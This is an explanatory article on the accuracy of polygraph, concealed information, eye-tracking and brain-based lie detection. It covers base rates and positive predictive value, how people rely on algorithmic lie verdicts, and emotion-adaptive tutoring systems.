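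The test assumes that liars react more strongly to the relevant questions and that truthful people react more strongly to the comparison questions. The second assumption is weaker, because even if Marta is innocent, she knows that the police care much more about the ring than about anything she took as a child. Higher stakes could make the test more accurate by making liars more worried about the relevant questions, or less accurate by making innocent people react like liars. The National Research Council found too little evidence to decide between these possibilities.

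Some innocent people may also have more reason than others to expect not to be believed. The Council mentions 1,141 tests from US Department of Defense training classes, in which truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees. No research report was available for those tests, and another 375 tests showed no reliable difference.

### The concealed information test

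In a concealed information test, the examiner tries to detect recognition, not lying. Suppose a ring was stolen, and only the police and the thief know what was taken. The examiner asks Marta, a suspect, about the stolen item and names a necklace, a brooch, a ring, a bracelet and a watch. If she knows nothing about the theft, the ring means no more to her than the other items. If she is the thief, she will recognise it, and recognising something significant tends to cause an orienting response, in which skin conductance rises, the heart slows, breathing becomes shallower and the pupils widen. The examiner repeats the procedure with other details, such as how the thief got in.

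An uninvolved person should have a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the ring. If there are *n* independent questions with five options each, the chance of reacting most strongly to the true item every time is:

P(all *n*) = (1/5)ⁿ

For five questions, this is 1/3,125, or 0.032 percent. But if the examiner required a perfect result, a thief who had forgotten one detail would pass. Allowing one miss raises the chance of a false alarm to:

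P(at least *n* − 1) = (1/5)ⁿ + *n* × (1/5)ⁿ⁻¹ × (4/5)

| Number of questions | Strongest reaction to the true item every time | Every time, or all but once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 0.67% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.16% |

The examiner can therefore choose an acceptable risk of false alarms before the test, which is impossible with the comparison question test. The risk depends on the scoring rule as well as the number of questions. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) used a traditional rule devised by the psychologist David Lykken, which gives the true item two points if it produces the largest skin response, one point if it produces the second largest, and otherwise none. The test had four questions with five scored items each, and a total of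 five points or more counted as recognition. If an uninvolved person's reactions are random, 63 of the 625 equally likely outcomes reach five points, so about 10 percent of uninvolved people would fail. In the experiment, 2 of the 17 innocent volunteers (12 percent) failed.

These calculations assume that the true item does not stand out to an innocent person, as a diamond ring would in a list with four umbrellas. They also assume that the details have not leaked. Ben-Shakhar describes two experiments in which innocent people who had learned the details were indistinguishable from guilty people when tested immediately. After a delay, the innocent people reacted less because they had forgotten more of the details than the guilty people had. In another experiment, researchers asked about actions ("Did you take the ring?") instead of knowledge, and half of the informed innocent people still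 failed.

The thief also has to remember the details. In *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, Gamer and Berti (2012) tested 20 volunteers a week after a mock crime and found larger skin responses to its central details than to peripheral ones. Even clear recognition does not prove guilt, because Marta could have witnessed the theft or heard about it from the thief.

Investigators often lack enough secret details for a good concealed information test. Japan is the only country that uses the method widely, with about 5,000 tests a year. Honts and colleagues compare this with the 817,338 criminal acts investigated there in 2018, which implies a test in about 0.6 percent of cases. According to *What's on your mind?* (2014), lie detectors work in more settings than the concealed information test but produce more false positives. The concealed information test can keep the risk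 of false accusation very low.

Examinees can sometimes deliberately distort the results of either test.

### The National Research Council's review

For its 2003 review, the National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy, but only 57 met its minimum standards and had usable data. Among other things, a study had to determine the truth independently of the polygraph, include both guilty and innocent people, and keep the scorers from knowing who was guilty. Most of the 57 were still weak. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), only 18 percent averaged 2 or better for internal validity, and only 9 percent for relevance to real use. The Council found no field experiments.

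Its accuracy index is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off. Equivalently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The median index was 0.86 in 52 laboratory datasets (3,099 tests) and 0.89 in 7 field datasets (582 tests). The middle half of all results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. In the laboratory, concealed information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

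An index of 0.86 does not mean that 86 percent of verdicts are correct, because that share also depends on the cut-off and on how many people are lying. Results also varied widely between studies. With cut-offs that wrongly flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, the tests caught 43 percent of liars in some studies and all of them in others.

The Council concluded that, among people like those in the studies, who had no training in defeating the test, tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought accuracy in ordinary police work was probably lower than the published figures. Medical tests usually perform worse in general use than in their first evaluations, partly because researchers begin with clear-cut cases and skilled operators, and the same is true of polygraph research.

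#### Employee screening

The Council refused to extend its conclusion to employee screening. Marta knows whether she took the ring, but if a screening examiner asks whether she has ever mishandled confidential information, she may not know whether leaving a computer unlocked counts. In screening, the relevant questions are also more like the comparison questions, because both are about general past conduct. Because spies are rare among employees, a test with the accuracy found in the studies would flag far more innocent people than spies.

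Only one available study reported results from a real screening programme. It covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, who answered questions about past convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The accuracy index was 0.81, but examiners scored the charts by overall impression, and the study did not meet the Council's minimum standards.

A simulation by the US Department of Defense produced a better index of 0.90, but the way it handled mistakes inflated that figure by making false positives look rarer than they were. People assigned to lie had to confess as soon as an examiner accused them. When an examiner accused a truthful person, further questioning could reveal an innocent reason for the reaction, and the researchers then removed some of these people from the results.

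In several screening simulations, examiners could tell that someone was lying but not which question they had lied about. In real screening, an examiner might then question a spy about the wrong subject, hear the spy admit a minor lapse, and stop there.

The Council did think screening might deter misconduct or prompt admissions. These benefits depend on people believing the polygraph works, so they are not evidence that it detects lies.

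### Confessions as ground truth

Researchers who study polygraph tests in real investigations usually rely on confessions to determine who was guilty, but the test result can affect who confesses. The Policing Project notes that police have used lie detectors as leverage to seek confessions. A guilty suspect who fails the test may face a long interrogation and confess, while one who passes may go home without confessing, which would leave the test's mistake out of the study.

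The Council shows how large this effect could be with a hypothetical city that has 300 guilty suspects:

| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects | 200 | 100 |
| Share who confess | 30% | 10% |
| Confessions, which enter the study | 60 | 10 |

The test's true sensitivity is 200/300, or 67 percent. In the study it appears to be 60/70, or 86 percent. More generally, if the true sensitivity is *s*, and guilty suspects who fail are *r* times as likely to confess as those who pass:

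apparent sensitivity = *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

A coin toss has a sensitivity of 50 percent, but with *r* = 3, as in the Council's example, its sensitivity would appear to be 75 percent. As *r* increases, the apparent sensitivity of any test that ever flags a guilty suspect approaches 100 percent.

The same process can hide false positives. Suppose police test several suspects by tossing a coin for each, and interrogate anyone who fails. If an innocent suspect fails and does not confess, the police may keep pursuing that person and leave the crime unsolved, so the case never enters the study. If the culprit fails and confesses, the confession confirms that result and clears everyone who passed earlier. The study would then contain only correct results, even though a coin produced them. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question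 technique*, use a similar thought experiment to show that a test no better than chance can look highly accurate. Honts and colleagues object that critics treat the thought experiment as evidence. They are right that it does not measure the size of the bias in real studies, but it does show that high accuracy in these studies is not enough to prove that the test works.

Some confessions are also false. In a 2019 study in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*, polygraph examiners could not tell juveniles' true confessions from false ones. Other evidence may not expose a false confession, because the confession can bias eyewitnesses and forensic examiners (Kassin et al., 2025).

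In a study of wrongful convictions cited by Honts and colleagues, 62.9 percent of the polygraph tests taken before conviction had supported the person's innocence. The rate among all innocent people who take the test is probably higher, because prosecutors may have dropped the cases of others who passed.

### The dispute since 2003

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners, reviewed the published research in 2011. It estimated accuracy at 0.89 for tests about a single event (95 percent confidence interval, 0.83 to 0.95) and 0.85 for tests covering several issues (0.77 to 0.93).

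A larger meta-analysis of the comparison question test, by Honts and colleagues, covers 138 datasets and 11,053 decisions. More than 40 percent of the datasets appeared after the Council finished collecting studies. Their main measure is the correlation between the truth and the examiner's verdict, with inconclusive results counted as halfway between "truthful" and "deceptive". The correlation averaged 0.69, which they convert to an accuracy index of 0.91.

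In 11 studies with typical results, 86 percent of the definite verdicts were correct. Examiners reached no verdict for 18.3 percent of innocent people and 10 percent of guilty people. If the two groups were equally large, examiners gave a correct verdict in about three-quarters of all tests.

Defenders of the polygraph answer doubts about laboratory evidence by arguing that the test seems to work better when more is at stake. The average correlation was 0.61 in studies with no incentive, 0.65 in those with some incentive and 0.76 in those with real consequences. Honts and colleagues conclude that experiments, if anything, underestimate accuracy in the field. But the studies with real consequences were essentially the field studies, and nearly all of those relied on confessions, which would also raise the correlation. Among the experiments alone, incentives made no statistically significant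 difference.

In two field studies, examiners tested pairs of people who gave contradictory accounts. At least one account in each pair had to be false, so researchers could estimate accuracy without a confession. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than the field average of 0.71. This is the best evidence against a large confession bias, but it comes from only two studies, and Iacono and Ben-Shakhar dispute the method. An examiner who has failed one member of a pair may also expect the other to pass.

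Iacono and Ben-Shakhar conclude that research quality has changed little since 2003 and that the error rate of the comparison question test is still unknown. Honts and colleagues call their accuracy estimate conservative because it includes studies that earlier reviewers had considered substandard. But poor methods do not always lower an estimate, and relying on confessions probably raises it.

The two sides are closer on the published figures than they sound, since an index of 0.91 is at the top of the Council's middle range. They disagree mainly about whether such figures apply to real suspects. The critics have the stronger case on this point, because collecting more studies does not remove a bias that nearly all the field studies share. Honts and colleagues themselves call the uniformity of the field methods a weakness.

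Both camps also have interests in the outcome. Many researchers who worked on the field studies work professionally with polygraphs or appear in court for or against them, and one member of the Honts team worked for Converus, a lie detection company. The Council worried that agencies that depend on polygraphs paid for most of the research, although it found that results differed little by funding source.

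Accuracy in practice also depends on how an agency uses the test. Honts calculated from US government data that 83 percent of innocent people tested under the FBI's policy would face interrogation. The policy treated inconclusive results as signs of deception because the FBI was far more concerned about missing a guilty person than about flagging an innocent one.

### How well tests of recognition work

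*Memory detection with the Concealed Information Test* (Meijer, Klein Selle and colleagues, 2014) combined laboratory studies of four signals. Its effect size is the difference, in standard deviations, between the scores of people who know the details and those of people who do not. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the effect size can be converted to the Council's accuracy index.

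| Signal | Effect size | Approximate accuracy index |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| Breathing | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Heart rate | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| P300 (a brain response) | 1.89 | 0.91 |

By this estimate, skin conductance alone does about as well as a full comparison question test does in the laboratory. Combining signals should do somewhat better. The method's main advantage over the comparison question test is still that it protects uninvolved people.

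Ben-Shakhar found only two published field studies, both from the Israeli police. In one, the tests wrongly flagged 2 percent of innocent people and missed 42 percent of the guilty. In the other, they wrongly flagged 5 percent and missed 20 percent. The police used only about two questions per test and gave each test straight after a comparison question test, when suspects' reactions may already have weakened. Better tests might have caught more of the guilty, but these data are not enough to estimate how many more.

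The signals work better in some people than in others. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, an experiment published in January 2026, concealed knowledge had no significant effect on breathing in 28 people. Nine of them showed no skin response in at least one condition. In the other 19, the effect size for skin conductance was 0.63, less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

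### Eye movements and pupils

EyeDetect, which Converus sells, is an automated test based on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A person reads true-or-false statements on a screen while a camera tracks their eyes. *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (Kircher and Raskin, 2016) describes a version with statements about two thefts, mixed with neutral statements. A program measures pupil size, reading behaviour and response times, and calculates the probability that the person is lying. The average pupil change is less than a tenth of a millimetre. Kircher and Raskin both have financial interests in Converus.

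The program mainly checks for a stronger reaction to one theft than to the other, and classifies people who react similarly to both as truthful. Someone who had committed both thefts might therefore pass, unless a comparison with the neutral statements revealed the deception.

The research did not fully confirm the original theory. Kircher and Raskin expected guilty people to read the incriminating statements more slowly, but the guilty people read them faster. The new explanation is that guilty people put extra effort into answering quickly. That fits their wider pupils, but it also means the theory can explain either faster or slower reading.

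| People tested | Guilty people caught | Innocent people cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Mock crimes, standard test | 82.8% | 89.0% |
| Mock crimes, people not used to build the model | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| 94 NSA employees, used to build the model | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| 60 NSA employees in a later validation | 50.0% | 80.8% |

The test was accurate on new people in mock crimes. In one case, a model built in an earlier experiment was about 85 percent accurate in a later one that included Spanish speakers. The test did much worse when researchers asked new employees of the NSA, a US intelligence agency, about minor security violations. Kircher and Raskin explain that the researchers could not offer these employees a reward for passing, that many employees knew failing had essentially no consequences, and that the researchers had to rely on employees' own reports of what they had done. These conditions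 could have lowered the measured accuracy. But job applicants also differ from students told to steal 20 dollars, so high accuracy with the students does not establish how well the test would work on applicants.

Utah Business' *Lie detector tests in Utah are now more accurate* (2022) reports that, by the company's figures, EyeDetect is 86 to 88 percent accurate and has more than 500 customers in 43 countries. Customers use it for purposes including hiring, border screening and parole. The article also quotes the claim that the algorithm is the same for every population, but Kircher and Raskin had to reduce the number of repetitions used for the pupil measures to get comparable results from Arabic speakers, and did not know why. Iacono said it was "astounding" that paying customers were using EyeDetect to screen people, according to a WIRED report quoted in ANZ Bluenotes' *An eye for a lie*.

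### Brain responses

Researchers can also look for recognition in EEG recordings. The P300 is a voltage peak that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol* describes a typical design, in which the true item appears in about 15 percent of trials and irrelevant items in about 70 percent. The remaining trials show a third kind of item that requires a different response, so the examiner can check that the person is paying attention. If the true item produces a larger P300 than the irrelevant ones, the examiner infers recognition.

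*Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2014) tested memories of people's ordinary activities, which is more realistic than testing memories of a mock crime. The test made no errors in telling apart 12 people who saw items from their own activities and 12 who saw only irrelevant items. But the groups were small. Even a test with a true error rate of 22 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 12 people.

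The large P300 effect in the meta-analysis also needs some qualification. In an earlier version of the analysis, 80 percent of the P300 studies came from J. Peter Rosenfeld's laboratory. The P300 did better than skin conductance when the items were personal, such as someone's own name, but not when they came from a mock crime. Offering money did not change the P300 in the incentive experiment, but this is only weak evidence that motivation doesn't affect it, because the stakes were much lower than the threat of prison.

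Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. *Deception research today* reports that specific brain regions have responded differently to crime-related and neutral items. Ben-Shakhar suggests that some of this activity comes from the effort to suppress a response. People suppress responses for many reasons, so detecting this effort does not by itself show the reason for it. The evidence for both brain methods comes from cooperative volunteers, and fMRI requires the person to keep still.

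### Machine-learned detectors

In one of the most direct recent comparisons, Celniak and colleagues tested a machine-learned detector against the polygraph. At a university in Kraków, 20 volunteers entered a lecturer's office, logged into the lecturer's email and copied exam questions, while 19 others waited. All 39 then took two concealed information tests. In one, an experienced examiner used a polygraph. In the other, a camera tracked the volunteers' gaze and pupils as they looked at sets of four pictures, one of which showed a detail of the crime.

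The team trained a classifier on 37 people at a time and tested it on the remaining two. It classified 37 of the 39 people correctly, or 94.9 percent. The polygraph classified 30 of 34 correctly, or 88.2 percent, and the examiner could not reach a conclusion about the other five. If those five count as failures, the polygraph's accuracy falls to 77 percent.

The result shows that gaze can reveal recognition in people whose data the classifier has not seen. It is much weaker evidence that eye tracking is better than the polygraph. The eye-tracking test had seven questions, each shown three times, while the polygraph test had four questions, each asked once. The polygraph score was also based only on the ranking of the skin responses, without using their size or any data on breathing and blood pressure. Among the people who received a verdict, the difference was two errors against four, which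 could easily be due to chance.

The 94.9 percent may also be somewhat too high, because the team appears to have chosen the classifier's settings by comparing scores on the same held-out people it used to report accuracy. Everyone also saw the same pictures, so the experiment tested the classifier on new people but not on a new crime. Emotion classifiers that may have learned to recognise particular film clips have a similar problem. The volunteers had little to lose, since their reward was a tour of a restricted laboratory and the chance to take a real polygraph test.

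Other work from 2026 is at an earlier stage. *Subtle Gaze and Pupil Dynamics* examines whether gaze and pupil size reveal recognition of familiar faces in a rapid stream of images. *No evidence for the utility of negative cues* tested a way to improve a test based on visual search and found no benefit. In one experiment, its 36 participants only read a scenario in which they had stolen something, which is even further from a real crime than a staged theft.

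Other detectors, such as iBorderCtrl, which an EU-funded project developed for border checks, analyse faces during an interview. Unlike a concealed information test, these interviews have no set of equally plausible alternatives from which to calculate an innocent person's chance of failing. Developers can estimate that chance only by testing innocent people in the same situation, with the same reasons to be nervous.

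## From test accuracy to a decision about a person

When a lie detector flags a traveller, the officer needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That probability, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the base rate as well as the test's sensitivity and specificity.

### Deriving the positive predictive value

Suppose an agency tests *N* people. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, *c* its specificity and *b* the base rate of guilt (so *b* and *c* no longer stand for cells of the earlier table). The test then flags:

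Guilty people: *s* × *Nb*

Innocent people: (1 − *c*) × *N*(1 − *b*)

The PPV is the guilty share of everyone flagged, and *N* cancels out:

PPV = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

The National Research Council illustrates the problem with 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expects of polygraphs in real screening. With a threshold that catches 8 of the spies, the test also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16 percent. Specificity is therefore 0.84, and:

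PPV = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) = 0.0008 / 0.1606 ≈ 0.005

About 0.5 percent of the flagged employees are spies, which matches a direct count of 8 in 1,606. The example has 200 false alarms for each spy caught. An appendix to the Council's review lists 208 for the same settings, but the difference is too small to matter.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [*s* / (1 − *c*)] × [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

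The first fraction on the right is the strength of the evidence. Here it is 0.80/0.16, so a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 5. For an employee, the odds of being a spy rise from 1:999 to 5:999. For a criminal suspect in a group where half are guilty, the odds of guilt rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83 percent. A test that is useful to detectives can therefore be nearly useless for screening employees. For half of the flagged employees to be spies, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 999. At the same sensitivity, the test could then flag only about 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees.

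The true PPV may be lower still if travellers are more nervous than the volunteers in the original study, because specificity would then fall.

### Choosing a threshold

An agency can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, so that the test flags only people with more suspicious scores. The Council gives figures for three thresholds on the same test:

| | Catches 80% of the guilty | Catches 50% | Catches 20% |
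|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 employees, 10 of them spies** | | | |
| Spies missed | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 340 | 39 |
| Flagged people who are spies | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Correct results overall | 84% | 97% | 99.5% |
| **10,000 suspects, half of them guilty** | | | |
| Guilty suspects missed | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Innocent suspects flagged | 800 | 170 | 19 |
| Flagged people who are guilty | 83% | 94% | 98% |
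| Correct results overall | 82% | 73% | 60% |

At the highest threshold, 39 of the 41 flagged employees are still innocent, and 8 of the 10 spies pass. A pass only lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent. Yet the Council found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believe a pass clears someone of suspicion. It argues that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, could well have passed a series of such tests.

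The Council's accuracy index is based on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of innocent people flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of guilty people caught on the vertical axis. The three thresholds in the table give the points (16%, 80%), (3.4%, 50%) and (0.4%, 20%). All three lie on the same curve, so the index is 0.90 whichever threshold the agency chooses. A company that quotes only the index has not disclosed how many innocent travellers its system would stop.

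The percentage of correct results is even less informative. For employees, it is highest at the threshold that misses the most spies, and an agency could reach 99.9 percent by clearing everyone without a test. The Council's text also gives 9,959 correct results at the highest threshold, but that is the number of people who passed, including 8 spies. The actual number of correct results is 9,953.

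Examiners may also apply different thresholds without realising it. In a 1981 experiment that the Council describes, six interpreters rated the same 30 polygraph charts on an eight-point scale of confidence in the person's guilt. If all six had used the same cut-off on that scale, the most cautious interpreter would have flagged 27 percent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 percent.

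The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. To minimise the expected cost, an agency should flag a person when:

P(score | guilty) / P(score | innocent) > [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and missing a spy is 1,000 times as bad as flagging a loyal employee. The right side is then about 1. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, as the Council assumes, the best threshold catches about 82 percent of spies and flags about 1,800 loyal employees. The threshold that catches only 20 percent of spies would be best if a miss were about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. The Council distrusts attempts to put numbers on these harms, with good reason, since people disagree about how to weigh a damaged career against a small chance of catching a spy. But the same formula can also be used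 to calculate, from an agency's threshold, the value the agency implicitly puts on an innocent person's time and reputation.

### Why a second test may not help

One remedy is to retest the flagged employees and act only on those who fail twice. The National Research Council explains that if the two tests' errors are independent, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false alarm rates. Two tests like the one above would together catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of spies and flag 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6 percent of loyal employees, or about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees. The PPV would rise from 0.5 to 2.4 percent.

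But the errors may have a common cause. Suppose a fifth of the loyal employees are anxious people who fail any such test 72 percent of the time, and the rest fail 2 percent of the time. The overall false alarm rate of one test is unchanged:

0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.16

The share of loyal employees who fail both tests is now:

0.2 × 0.72² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.104

That is about 1,039 people instead of 256, nearly all of them anxious. Even if the two tests' misses are independent, the PPV is only 0.6 percent, and the second test misses one or two more spies. Replacing a sweat sensor with a pulse sensor would not solve this if anxiety affects both.

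Flagging anyone who fails either test has the opposite effect. If the tests' errors were independent, this rule would catch 96 percent of spies but flag 29 percent of loyal employees. In both cases, the second test is most useful when it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as bank records or a search of a suitcase.

### The defence that a human will check

Agencies can reply that a flag only prompts a human check. The Council recommends using flags this way for any agency that insists on polygraph screening. It also points out that doctors use imperfect screening tests because they often have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive, and that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

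How well the defence works depends on what the check can establish. An officer can settle the matter in minutes by opening a suitcase, but an investigator cannot easily prove that an employee has never spied. According to a commission whose findings the Council summarises, the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years.

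If the check is a person's judgement, that person must be able to recognise when the machine is wrong. Experiments on text and video suggest that people often cannot, and that small changes in how they receive the machine's verdict affect how much they rely on it.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked 2,040 online participants to judge one statement each about a stranger's weekend plans. The participants knew that half of the statements in the collection were false, and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Without help, 19 percent made an accusation and 46 percent judged correctly. An algorithm trained on such statements was right 67 percent of the time. When everyone saw its verdict, accusations rose to 30 percent and accuracy to 56 percent, still well below the algorithm's own.

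Other participants could buy the verdict for five pence, and about a third did. When the verdict was "lie", 85 percent of these buyers made an accusation, compared with 40 percent of the people who had received it automatically. Seeing the verdict seems to account for most of the buyers' accusations, rather than a greater readiness to accuse from the start. Among participants who asked for a verdict and were refused, 28 percent made an accusation, not significantly more than the 21 percent among those who had not asked.

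Following this algorithm would be much riskier where lies are rare. It labelled 81 percent of the lies and 47 percent of the true statements as lies. With equal numbers of each, 63 percent of the statements it labelled as lies were lies. If one statement in 100 were a lie and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 1.7 percent.

People can also reject good advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents, along with the judgements of a fictitious AI model. Participants knew whether the model was 54 or 89 percent accurate. They departed further from its judgement when it indicated a lie, especially when its stated confidence was high. This pattern may partly reflect how departure was measured, because anyone who ignored the model and tended to believe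 the statements would also be furthest from its most confident accusations. The effect on accuracy is clearer, since participants with the better model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. Participants with the weaker model did not perform significantly better than the model alone.

Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, in which a program alone was 69 percent accurate. When people could adjust or overrule its predictions, accuracy fell to chance.

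Telling people how accurate a system is can prevent some of the harm from a bad one. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants tried to identify the real one and could then switch to an AI adviser's answer. When the adviser was right only 20 percent of the time and participants did not know this, they became less accurate than they had been on their own. Disclosing the figure prevented this loss. Participants had expected the adviser to be much more accurate than it was, and an officer given a new system without its error rates could make the same mistake.

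The timing of an algorithm's advice may also affect how people use it. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) showed people clips from a game show in which contestants promised to share a prize and then secretly chose whether to share or steal it. An algorithm's warnings and reassurances influenced viewers' predictions much more when they appeared before the clip than after it, and only the early ones significantly improved accuracy. The algorithm was more accurate than the viewers, so relying on it helped them. An early flag from a poor algorithm could lead an officer to interpret a traveller's ordinary nervousness as guilt. If officers recorded their own judgement first, it would be a more independent check on the algorithm, but they might then ignore the algorithm even when it was right.

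None of these experiments involved trained officers or bodily signals, and the participants had little to lose. An officer may face blame for releasing a smuggler whom the system had flagged, which could make a flag harder to overrule.

### Predicting what someone will do

At the time of the test, a traveller either is or isn't lying about the contents of a suitcase, but whether they will attack someone next month is not yet settled. A person may abandon a plan, or form one after passing the test, so predictions of future acts would sometimes be wrong even if the test read present intentions perfectly.

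Predictions are also hard to check. If officers detain a flagged traveller and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or stopped an innocent person. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, who never get the chance to betray the organisation. The Council suggests comparing the polygraph scores of people who were hired with their later security violations, but it knew of no study that had done so. Such a study would leave out the applicants with the most suspicious scores.

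Games avoid these problems. In the show that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, contestants almost always promised to share, but 46 percent then chose to steal. The programme recorded every choice, so their algorithm could learn from many examples of both outcomes. The labels for the weekend plans in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues were less certain, because they came from what the writers said they intended, and nobody checked what they did.

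Serious crimes are much rarer. The Council mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. The true rate would be higher if other spies went undetected. At 1 in 100,000, a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 84 percent specificity would flag about 20,000 innocent people for every spy it caught.

Even measuring the test's sensitivity would be difficult. Researchers would have to test about a million people, and learn what all of them later did, to expect 10 true cases. If the test detected 8 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 44 to 97 percent. Developers can get more examples by telling volunteers to act out a harmful plan, but those volunteers do not intend to hurt anyone, so a classifier trained on them learns to recognise people following an experimenter's instructions.

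## Systems that change their behaviour to suit an inferred state

Tutoring programs, watches and games can act on their inferences many times an hour with nobody reviewing each decision, whereas an officer who receives a flag makes one decision about one traveller. A single mistake by such a system usually does much less harm than a wrongful accusation, but the mistakes are frequent, and the system's actions affect what it senses next.

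*I Feel Your Pain*, by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, describes Affective AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as physics through conversation. It infers boredom, confusion or frustration from the dialogue and from the learner's body movements and facial features, and adjusts its response accordingly. If a learner seems mildly bored, the tutor might admit that the material can be dull and offer to help, with a matching facial expression and tone of voice. The program then reads the learner's reaction and updates its estimate.

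*Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (Neupane, Saha and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fitbit's Sense 2 watch responds to bodily signs of stress by asking the wearer to log a mood and offering a choice of exercises. In Nevermind, a horror game from 2015, software estimates the player's fear from a heart rate sensor or a webcam, and the game gets harder as that estimate rises. Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface analyses a speaker's tone as well as their words so that a language model can adapt its spoken reply.

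Researchers have also begun to connect language models to brain signals. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that estimates a user's attention from EEG and eye tracking, and adjusts the depth and presentation of its answers. It might also suggest a break to a tired user. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate from EEG how satisfied people were with generated images, and used those estimates to guide the image generator. They found that EEG could predict satisfaction, and they hope the method will help people who have difficulty speaking or typing.

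### When adapting pays

Suppose a tutor can interrupt a student with encouragement. If the student is frustrated, the interruption brings a gain *G*. If the student is concentrating, it causes a loss *L*. When the tutor infers frustration and is right with probability *p*, the average result of interrupting is:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only if:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The probability *p* is the positive predictive value, so it depends on how often students are frustrated. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent, and students are frustrated 20 percent of the time. In 100 moments, it flags 16 of the 20 frustrated ones and 16 of the 80 others, so *p* is 0.5. If *G* is 1 and *L* is 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. The average result of an interruption is then:

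0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1

The tutor would do better to ignore the student's feelings, even though its detector is right 80 percent of the time. At the same sensitivity, the detector's specificity would have to exceed about 93 percent for interruptions to help on average. If a less disruptive message reduced *L* to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.33, and the same detector would produce an average gain of 0.25 per interruption.

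Even a correct label may lead to the wrong action. D'Mello and colleagues point out that students can be bored because the work is too easy or too hard, and harder exercises would help only the first group. They cite an experiment in which telling less competent students that mathematics was relevant to their lives made them value it less. The *p* in the formula should therefore be the probability that the action suits the student, which may be lower than the probability that the student is bored.

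The formula also compares acting with doing nothing, but a tutor could instead encourage every student. If encouragement helps students who are calm as much as those who are frustrated, the tutor does not need a detector. To justify the sensing, a trial has to show that help works better when the detector determines its timing.

### Trials of tutoring systems

In the main trial of Affective AutoTutor, D'Mello, Graesser and others randomly assigned 84 learners to use either that system or the original AutoTutor, which did not respond to their emotions. Each learner had two 30-minute sessions. Those with little prior knowledge learned more from the affective version, but only in the second session. More knowledgeable learners did worse with it in the first session.

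The system as a whole therefore helped some learners, but inferring their feelings may have contributed nothing. Only one group had a tutor that gave encouragement and showed emotion, and beginners might benefit from encouragement regardless of when it is given.

ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, infers uncertainty from a learner's tone and words, and gives a further explanation when an answer is correct but sounds unsure. D'Mello and colleagues describe a 2011 trial in which 72 learners, in three groups, received these explanations when the program detected uncertainty, at random points, or not at all. The first group learned slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The detector missed many opportunities to respond, so a better one might have produced a clearer benefit.

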